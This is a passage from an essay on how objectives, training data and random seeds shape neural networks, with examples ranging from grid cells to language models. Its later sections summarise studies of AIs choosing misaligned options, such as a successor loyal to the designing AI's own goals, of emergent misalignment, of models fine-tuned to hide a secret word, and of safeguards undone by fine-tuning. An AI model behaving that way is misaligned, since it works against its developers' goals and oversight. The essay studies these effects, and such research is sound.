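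The published record partly supports this reply. Sorscher and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the patterns depend "sensitively on the shape of the place cell tuning curves". *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller version of the theory, and a summary box on its first page lists non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs as essential. But the highlights on the same page list only path integration and non-negative firing. Someone who read only the highlights would overestimate the task's role in producing the patterns, so Schaeffer and colleagues' complaint about emphasis is fair, even though the centre-surround requirement was in print all along.

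In their rejoinder, Schaeffer and colleagues said that their criticism had never been about fine-tuning. They objected that researchers had chosen an unlikely target because it produced grids, then presented the grids as a natural result of learning to navigate. They also ran new experiments, which disagree with Sorscher and colleagues on several points of fact:

| Question | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
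|---|---|---|
| Do bell-shaped targets produce lattices? | Yes, with suitable settings | Only with additions such as 50% dropout, a high learning rate and the Adam optimiser |
| Do grids survive changes in the target's width? | Yes, from 11 to 13 cm | Not across the range from 8 to 20 cm, even in larger networks |
| Does non-negative firing favour hexagons over squares? | Yes | It raises scores for both, and raises the square scores more |

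The first two disagreements are smaller than they look. A lattice can be stable over 2 centimetres and not over 12, and both sides agree that some settings turn bell-shaped targets into square lattices. Removing the dropout eliminated the lattices but did not make the networks worse at path integration, so the task did not require them. The finding about squares challenges the theory more directly.

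Schaeffer and colleagues had also found that meeting the theory's condition doesn't guarantee grids. They trained 1,086 networks on differences of bell curves within the range where the theory allows grids. Only one matched the grid scores of networks trained on a difference of softmaxes, and two reruns of it with different seeds scored poorly. The theory describes the best way to encode the target and leaves out how a recurrent network learns, so it shows which targets make grids possible but not how often training will produce them.

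An earlier study by another team, Li, Deng and Wang's *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), supports the same conclusion. They used a network like Banino's and got hexagonal patterns only when they combined a low learning rate with strict limits on the size of each update. A higher learning rate produced four-sided patterns. They also found grid-like units in a network with no memory that estimated its position in a room from a picture. Grids disappeared when the simulated place cells covered only part of the room, although training still reached a very low error.

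### Whether a list of conditions is an explanation

Both sides' results show that learning to path integrate doesn't produce hexagonal grids by itself, and that networks can develop them without path integrating. Sorscher and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the existence of grid cells doesn't imply the task of path integration. The two sides still disagree about how much the conditions explain.

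Sorscher and colleagues regard finding the conditions that produce hexagons as an achievement. Some outside researchers agreed, including Frey, Mathis and Mathis, who praised them in *NeuroAI* (2023) for identifying the precise implementation choices that lead to hexagons and explaining why earlier models had produced different lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues regard those choices as evidence that researchers had put the answer into the model. They think nobody would have predicted grid cells this way before experimenters had found them.

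I think the theory explains why these artificial networks have grids. It accounts for the failures, most of the successes and the grid spacing. It is much less convincing about the brain, mainly because it depends on centre-surround place cells, which nobody has observed. The small share of networks with grids is a weaker objection, because evolution could have settled on unusual parameters. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

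Sorscher and colleagues had other evidence that their network resembled the brain. It worked beyond the walls of its training box, and its stable activity patterns formed a torus (a doughnut shape), as those of real grid cells do. It also predicted the firing of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats almost as well as recordings from another rat did. But random patterns matched to the recordings' averages and correlations predicted the firing about equally well, so this last result is weak evidence that the network has the right mechanism. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that trained networks do well on such tests partly because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives the fitting procedure more patterns to combine.

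### One module or several

The theory's networks also develop only one module, while a rodent has several. In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a 2026 review in the journal eLife, Dorrell and Whittington argue that this failure helps show what the brain's objective is. They compare theories by which features of real grid cells each one reproduces.

They find that path integration does explain why the lattices in a module share an orientation. Models optimized only for an efficient code for position can produce hexagonal lattices, but the lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees, which experimenters don't see in animals. Adding path integration aligns them. If every lattice in a module is a shifted copy of the others, one active cell and a movement are enough to determine which cell should fire next, anywhere in the room. Aligned lattices are inefficient for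 a code that only has to identify positions, because two positions that produce the same response in one cell also produce the same response in every other cell in the module.

A network develops several modules only if the objective also rewards a code that a nonlinear decoder can read. In the corridor example, a decoder that adds the activity of cell 1 in the small module and cell 3 in the large one gets 2 at step 7, but it gets 1 rather than 0 at steps 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11, where only one of the two cells is active. No weighted sum of the seven cells is 1 at step 7 and 0 everywhere else, so the decoder needs a threshold or some other nonlinear step. Combining modules therefore does little to improve an objective that depends on weighted sums, as the place-cell targets do. Dorrell and Whittington's alternative objective stops rewarding the network for separating two positions once their codes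 are far enough apart, so training concentrates on positions whose codes are still too similar.

When neurons are scarce and can't have negative activity, the best codes in their calculations are:

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells with one field each | one grid module |
| Nonlinear | place cells with several fields each | several grid modules |

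When neurons are plentiful, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So the explanation also requires a limit on the number of neurons, which a description of the task would leave out.

Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without researchers building them in. One is their own, and the other is from *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), by Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others. That paper uses no place-cell targets and instead trains networks both to path integrate and to spread their codes for different positions well apart. Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading critics of the path-integration account, therefore kept path integration in their own model.

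Animals also have cells that fire only for a particular combination of grid position and heading, which neither model can reproduce. Ordinary recurrent networks could in principle reproduce them, but seem to work differently. Two teams found that band-like units did the path integration in such networks, which could work without their grid-like units. Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, had found that removing the most grid-like units from their own network badly damaged its navigation.

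The referees were less confident than Dorrell and Whittington that real grid cells perform path integration. Path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments, and grids become less regular in large or three-dimensional spaces. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their account of the experiments, but they still think the evidence as a whole favours path integration. One referee also raised the possibility that several modules exist for a different reason and need a separate theory.

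### Choices hidden inside the objective

The networks in the 2022 sweep all had the same task, but their objectives differed. Training minimised the mismatch between each network's output and a target $p(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is the animal's true position and $p$ is the code the researchers chose to represent it. Changing the code changes the function that training minimises, but not the task. Switching from squared to absolute error had the same effect on the one-weight network in the first section.

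The sweep is therefore not good evidence against explaining networks by their objectives, because the shape of the target predicted fairly well which networks could develop grids. But "path integration" didn't describe the objective fully enough to predict individual units. Even the exact objective wasn't always enough, since the learning rate, dropout and seed could also change the outcome.

Details of this kind also affect what researchers can conclude when a model matches the brain. One of the eLife referees distinguished two ways of using such a model. Biologists who know the constraints on a circuit can try different tasks to see which one produces the observed cells, while those who know the task can look for the constraints. The referee warned against doing both at once, because researchers can then adjust the constraints until their preferred task produces the observed cells.

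Dorrell and Whittington disagreed with this division, saying that nearly every theory of this kind has parameters and that researchers should judge the task and the parameters together by what they predict. This is reasonable if some of the predictions played no part in choosing the parameters. Hexagons are weak evidence for a model whose target researchers chose because it produced hexagons, but the alignment of the lattices is better evidence if nobody adjusted the model to get it.

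Another remedy is to leave researchers fewer choices. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), grid cells and place cells emerge in the same model. Simply connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells didn't work. The successful model also reproduces several findings largely unrelated to grid cells' hexagonal firing patterns, including how the cells respond when an experimenter removes a wall and that place cells appear before grid cells in young animals.

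## Retraining with one ingredient changed

Schaeffer and colleagues varied many choices at once and needed more than 11,000 networks to see which ones mattered. Researchers who already suspect one ingredient can use a simpler method called counterfactual retraining. They train the network again with only that ingredient changed, then check whether the property they care about has changed too. Researchers can't do this with animals because they can't raise the same animal twice.

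### What the comparison shows

The experiment needs a measurable property, an ingredient to change, and runs that match in every other respect. It also needs several seeds for each version, because two runs of the same recipe can turn out differently. Suppose a score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. If researchers train each version once, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points even when the change has no effect. With eight runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 2 points.

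A clear difference supports only the claim that, with the rest of this recipe unchanged, changing the ingredient changes the property by a certain amount on average. Finding no difference is harder to interpret. For example, Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentions two months, and the circle of months survived. Those sentences therefore aren't necessary for the circle, but they may still help to produce it in ordinary training.

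Data are the hardest ingredient to change in isolation. In the one-weight network from the first section, the weight starts at 1 and reaches 2.12 after one step on the example (2, 6) and then one on (1, 5). Two natural ways of training the network without (1, 5) lead to opposite conclusions about whether that example raised or lowered the weight.

| Second step | Final weight | Apparent effect of (1, 5) |
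|---|---|---|
| On (1, 5), as in the original run | 2.12 | |
| Skipped | 1.80 | raised the weight by 0.32 |
| On (2, 6) again | 2.28 | lowered the weight by 0.16 |

Both answers are correct. Skipping the step compares training on the example with no further training, while replacing it compares training on the example with training on something else. Researchers who delete documents from a language model's training text must also choose between leaving the gap, which shortens the new model's training, and filling it, which trains the new model on extra text. Either way, documents on one subject tend to differ from the rest in style and difficulty, so deleting them usually changes the style and difficulty of the training text as well as its subject matter.

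### Why a brain might have face areas

Parts of the human visual cortex respond mainly to faces. Neuroscientists know where these regions are, but are less sure why the brain has them rather than one system for recognising everything. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) propose using trained networks to answer questions like this. If networks optimised for a task share a peculiarity with people who perform it, and other networks don't, the peculiarity may result from becoming good at the task.

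Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained convolutional networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on one task did poorly on the other, but the network trained on both did well at both, and its later stages had largely split into separate parts for faces and objects. Switching off the units that mattered most for faces impaired face recognition much more than object recognition, and switching off those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* reports a similar arrangement in the brain, with general visual processing first and face-specific processing at the end. Kanwisher concluded there that the brain has a separate system for faces because "that is what an optimized solution looks like."

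The experiment shows that a separate face system can arise without a built-in preference for faces. But changing the task also changed the pictures, since a network that learns only about objects sees few faces. In 2023, Dobs, Kanwisher and others controlled for this in a study of the face inversion effect, people's unusual difficulty recognising upside-down faces. Networks trained to tell people apart showed the effect, but networks trained to categorise objects didn't, even when the researchers also trained them to detect faces and matched the amount of exposure to faces. Other changes to the training changed the effect too. A network trained on upside-down faces did worse on upright ones, and a network trained to tell cars apart did worse on upside-down cars.

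This is a much better experiment than checking whether one trained network resembles people, because the researchers changed the task in several ways and correctly predicted the result each time. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, took the same approach to people's tendency to see faces in objects such as electrical sockets. They trained networks on different combinations of identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. Networks whose training included object categorisation represented these illusory faces in a more human-like way.

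An untrained network is also a useful comparison. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that some units respond selectively to faces even when all the weights are random. Face selectivity by itself therefore isn't evidence that a network learned to recognise faces. The inversion effect is better evidence, because it depended on which task the network had learned.

These experiments show that training a certain kind of network on a task is enough to produce a property. None of them changed a brain's training, so the claim that the brain has the property for the same reason also depends on how similar the brain's learning is to the network's. A different history could have given the brain the same property.

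### Changing the statistics of the data

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, surprised many researchers because nobody had trained models for it directly. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether the statistics of the training data could explain it.

The researchers used handwritten characters instead of text so that they could control the statistics of the training data exactly. Each training sequence contained eight labeled characters, followed by one more for the network to label. In some sequences, the last character's class had already appeared several times, much as a name that appears once in a news story tends to appear again. In the others, the earlier characters didn't help, and the network had to remember labels from training. At test time,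 the researchers used characters the network had never seen and gave them arbitrary labels in the sequence, so the network couldn't rely on remembered labels.

Networks learned from the sequence when enough of the training data came in bursts and there were many classes. Otherwise, they relied on memory. Making some classes much more common than others, roughly as Zipf's law describes for words, let one network do both. Recurrent networks trained on the same data didn't learn from the sequence as transformers did, so these statistics aren't sufficient by themselves. The results make it plausible that similar patterns in text contribute to in-context learning in language models, but experiments on handwritten characters can't show how much.

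Other researchers have edited real training text. English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", although "a" doesn't normally go with a plural noun. The construction is rare, and a language model that accepts it might have memorised examples. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained small models on a corpus about as large as a child's experience of language, then removed every sentence with this construction and trained new ones. The new models still preferred it to scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". Further deletions suggested that the models had generalised from related phrases like "a few days", which also combine "a" with a plural.

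Here, the removal experiment answers a question that would be hard to settle by looking inside the model, because a model can't have memorised an example it was never trained on. The filtering still has to be thorough, since the model could have memorised even a few missed sentences.

Tian Qin and colleagues used a similar method in 2024 to study how models turn statements into questions. "The dog can bark" becomes "Can the dog bark?" by moving "can" to the front. A model could learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or the one that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give the same answer here, but for "The dog that can bark will run", only the second gives the correct "Will the dog that can bark run?"

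The questions in the training data fitted both rules, and Qin and colleagues varied the syntax of the other sentences. Models trained on many sentences with a clause embedded in the middle, such as "that can bark", tended to learn the correct rule, while those trained on simpler sentences tended to learn the shortcut. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the study as evidence that the composition of the data determines which kind of rule a model learns. However, the outcome also depended on the random seed when the data contained an intermediate mixture of the two sentence types. Averaging those runs could suggest that the models partly learned both rules, although no individual model did.

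### Leaving a subject out of pretraining

These experiments used small models, partly because each new version requires a full training run. By 2025, researchers were running similar experiments on models with several billion parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model would lack hazardous biological knowledge if its training text contained none. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

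O'Brien and colleagues' simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This took out 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A second version sent the flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which approved many of them, so this version removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. They also used approved scientific documents as replacements to keep the proportion of scientific text similar.

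The test had to be designed as carefully as the training. In the standard set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, they had the models assess each answer separately, so that they couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. They kept their general knowledge.

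O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous material no longer produces its usual activations. Applied to the unfiltered model, circuit breaking at first worked about as well as filtering. But when they fine-tuned both kinds of model on harmless Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model soon recovered the hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models did not. Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, the filtered models had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

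The durability of filtering is good evidence that these facts came from the documents O'Brien and colleagues removed. Circuit breaking seems to have made the knowledge harder to reach without deleting it. But the test's 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the original training, and the researchers say a determined attacker could do more. The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to reason with them.

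Filtering may work less well for tendencies than for facts. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a precise fact may appear in only a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without knowing any particular fact. The model may even need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

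### Changing what a model reads about AI

Much of the internet's writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seize power, and some researchers suspect that models trained on it learn to predict that they will behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing O'Brien's unfiltered model, as a baseline, with new 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different text about AI.

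For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and filled the gap with repeats of other documents. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs in difficult situations chose what their developers would want in one set of these documents and the opposite in the other.

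The models then answered questions with two options. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text about AI in training | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
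|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bottom two rows make the best comparison because their documents covered the same situations, in similar numbers, and differed mainly in what the AI chose to do. Either row is harder to compare with the baseline, which had no synthetic documents. The aligned examples also affected answers about situations they didn't cover, so the model hadn't only memorised answers to particular questions.

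The evidence that ordinary writing about AI causes harm is weaker. The researchers presented the options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned one half the time. The scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that, so they could come from a model with firm but mixed preferences or from one with hardly any preference. Removing the discussion of AI lowered the score, but it also removed over 9% of the documents and meant repeating others in training.

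Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, because each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their error bars show variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. The random seed could therefore explain the 6-point rise from the misaligned examples, though probably not the 36-point drop from the aligned ones.

They then gave all four models the same post-training, which taught them to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with aligned examples 9%, so post-training didn't erase the difference between them. But the model with misaligned examples now did better than the baseline, reversing their original order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for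 post-training to target. If so, the effect of an ingredient in pretraining depends on the training that follows.

The comparison may also be unfair to post-training, which mostly used examples about dangerous requests and toxic language. Examples about AIs seeking power might have worked better. The model with aligned examples became slightly worse after post-training. Its early training also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

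The timing of the aligned examples mattered less than the name "pretraining" suggests. Tice and colleagues also trained a model that was given the aligned examples only in an extra stage, which made up about the last 1% of training and used less than a tenth as many synthetic documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. Before post-training, late documents had a larger effect than early ones.

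### Fine-tuning as a substitute

Researchers who want to know what an ingredient does often fine-tune a finished model on it, because this takes far less compute than training again from scratch. But a short period of training on one subject can affect a model in ways that the same documents might not if they were scattered through a varied corpus.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained some of them to believe false facts, for example, and others to hide a secret word. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This average often revealed what the fine-tuning had been about.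 When they added a multiple of it to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model wrote about cakes in response to unrelated requests.

An AI agent with access to these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at finding specific details. When Minder and colleagues removed the traces from a model's activations, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which suggests that the model had overfitted to the subject.

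Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made it harder for the model to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Minder and colleagues warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as substitutes for models with broader fine-tuning, such as conversational training. The same caution seems reasonable for pretraining, which is broader still. Tice and colleagues' late-stage models are probably better substitutes than most, because half the text in their extra stage was ordinary.

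### Predicting the result of a retraining

Even if each retraining run is quick, retraining is too slow when the question concerns every training example. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, so there are about 1.25 billion ways to remove just two. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large sample of subsets and used the results to predict what training on other subsets would produce.

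They built a separate prediction formula, a datamodel, for each photograph they wanted a network to label. The quantity it predicts is the margin, meaning the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any wrong one. The network is right when the margin is positive. For a network trained on a subset $S'$ of the images, the formula is

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

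Each training image $i$ has a number $\theta_i$, which is added to the total if that image is in the subset. The researchers found these numbers by linear regression, with a penalty that pushed most of them to zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the photograph shows a cat and that $\theta_0$ is 0.2. One training image of a very similar cat contributes 0.9, another cat 0.4, and a dog that looks like a cat −0.5. With all three images, the predicted margin is 1.0. Removing the first cat image lowers it to 0.1, so the network should still be right. Removing both cat images lowers it to −0.3, so the network should get the photograph wrong.

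Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds, so a machine with eight processors could train them all in about a week. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted margins and the average margins of real networks was above 0.99. Training's average effect on the margin for one photograph is therefore close to a simple sum, even if training itself is as hard to follow as Stein and Raidl say.

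The formulas also worked when the researchers chose which images to remove. For half of the test photographs, they could make networks give the wrong answer by removing fewer than 200 of the 50,000 training images. When they mislabeled images instead of removing them, 35 were enough. The training images with the largest $\theta_i$ often looked very like the test photograph, and some were close enough to count as leaks from the test set. A datamodel can therefore show which images a prediction depends on, but not how the network uses them.

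Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times. Influence functions avoid retraining by calculating what would happen if one example counted slightly more or less. Give every example an importance $v_i$, which multiplies its contribution to the loss. Normally each is 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. If $f(v)$ is whatever we want to predict about the trained network, then

$$f(v) \approx f(1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i}(v_i - 1)$$

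where $f(1)$ is the result with every importance at its normal value. The slope $\partial f/\partial v_i$ is the influence of example $i$.

The one-weight network shows how good the approximation is. If (2, 6) has importance 1 and (1, 5) has importance $v$, full training ends at a weight of

$$w = \frac{12 + 5v}{4 + v}$$

With both examples the weight is 3.4, and the slope there is 0.32, so the influence function predicts that removing (1, 5) will lower the weight to 3.08. It actually falls to 3. The error is large because we removed half the data. If there were 99 copies of (2, 6), the predicted change would be within 0.3% of the true one.

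### A fresh run or this particular model

The weight has a simple formula here because training always ends at the same minimum. In a large network, the result also depends on the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same example can have different effects in different runs.

In the run that takes one step on each example, the final weight is 2.12 if (1, 5) comes second and 2.04 if it comes first. Skipping (1, 5) gives 1.80. The example therefore contributes 0.32 when it comes second and 0.24 when it comes first. If the order is random, the best prediction for a new run is the average, 0.28, although neither order produces that contribution.

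People need both kinds of answer. A developer deciding whether to include a set of documents in the next model wants to know what a fresh run would do, while someone investigating why an existing model gave a harmful answer wants to know how the data affected that particular model. Datamodels suit the developer's question because they average over many runs. Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse the two questions, and that data seen later in training have more influence on a model. Later data also had more influence in the toy example and in Tice and colleagues' base models.

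*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method for calculating how much each training example affected a trained network's prediction. The method holds the starting weights and the data order fixed, so only a change in the data can change the result. It then works backwards through the whole training run one step at a time, much as backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers, and adds up each example's effect on the prediction through each update. Earlier methods for large networks only approximated the influence function, but this one calculates it exactly.

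To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained, and compared the real losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation for a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the earlier methods, which were designed to predict the average of fresh runs, not one particular run.

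Accuracy fell as more data was removed, and was noticeably lower at 20%. We would expect this from the toy example, since the formula assumes small changes. The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many predictions to explain, because each one takes three to five times as much as training the model.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's importance changes the outcome in a regular way. Many standard recipes aren't. Researchers can often find a similar recipe that is, but then they are explaining a model with a slightly different history. They can also train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but this ignores the earliest data.

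In both of their language-model tests, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned the model and removed examples at random. O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8% of the pretraining documents, chosen because they dealt with related subjects. Ilyas and Engstrom's method is most accurate for much smaller and more random changes, so finding out what a whole subject contributes to a language model still means retraining the model.

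## Same recipe, different networks

Training a network twice with the same recipe but different seeds produces two different networks. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this difference by fixing the starting weights and the data order. But anyone predicting a network before training it can't know what a particular seed will do, so they can predict only what runs with different seeds have in common.

### A hundred copies of BERT

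BERT is a language model from 2018 that needs only a little fine-tuning to adapt to a new task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

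On the standard test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They all got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose a shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In the examples below, the first sentence doesn't imply the second, so a network that relies on the shortcut gets them wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

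| Sentence pair | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

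The standard test missed these differences because its questions came from the same source as the training examples, where the shortcut usually works. If only one question in 100 distinguishes the shortcut from the correct rule, two networks that differ only in which one they use can score at most one percentage point apart. For the same reason, the training objective hardly changes when a network replaces one rule with the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the objective has many equally attractive local minima, so the starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. They found that the networks that relied on the shortcut and those that used syntax lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher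 loss between them.

Every network failed on the passive sentences in the last row, however, so testing a few of them would have been enough to predict that the next one would fail too.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same problem in many other applications (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data.

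Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

The early case numbers therefore determine this difference but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only about 1.5%. If someone fits the model by gradient descent, the forecast depends on the starting value of $D$.

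D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different seeds. They compared these with 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger set of images. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
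| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

A network's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on the altered ones. The larger network was much more accurate on all of them, but its runs still varied far more on some altered images than on ordinary ones.

The differences can matter in practice. Ten versions of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. In another test, 100 language models were all between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out which person a pronoun referred to. But the correlation between each model's associations of gender with occupation and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

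Networks can also fail on unfamiliar data for reasons other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the labels, so we would expect most runs of that recipe to rely on it. Changing the seed wouldn't fix this, and the developers would need different data or a different objective. When a recipe is underspecified, by contrast, some runs may already behave well, but people need a further test to find them.

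### Ten runs of the same language model

Pretraining a language model from scratch leaves more to chance than fine-tuning, because the seed affects all the starting weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new training runs to an existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seeds changed the starting weights and how the training program arranged the text into batches.

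Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly stable from seed to seed. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers, both at the largest size and both with spikes in their loss during training. But models with similar scores often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If each question has four options and models choose each option equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of questions, compared with 25% by chance.

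Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds of each size to find out when these differences arise. They compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $s$. The result is zero if the models agree exactly. Averaged over many contexts, it went through four phases:

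| Training steps | What happens between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | little change | giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | they quickly become more alike | learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | they quickly become less alike | starting to use the context |
| after 2,000 | larger models slowly become more alike again | making better use of the context |

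The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. This is possible because models can be partly right about a context in many different ways, whereas word frequencies are the same for every seed.

The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had begun, while larger ones reconverged faster. Models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more about rare words at the end of training than at the start. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes similar results for the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him", where larger models with different seeds again agreed earlier and more closely.

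### When the average describes no network

Suppose that half of all runs reach 90% on some task and the other half reach 10%. The recipe's average score is 50%, but no network scores close to that. A second recipe whose runs all score between 48% and 52% could have the same average, so recipes with equal averages don't necessarily produce similar networks.

Now suppose that larger models are more likely to succeed, but that successful runs still score 90% and failed ones 10%:

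| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 10% |
| 40% | 42% | 10% |
| 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% |

The average rises smoothly, but the most common result jumps from 10% to 90%. Researchers who train one model of each size will probably see a jump too, and may conclude that the ability requires a certain size.

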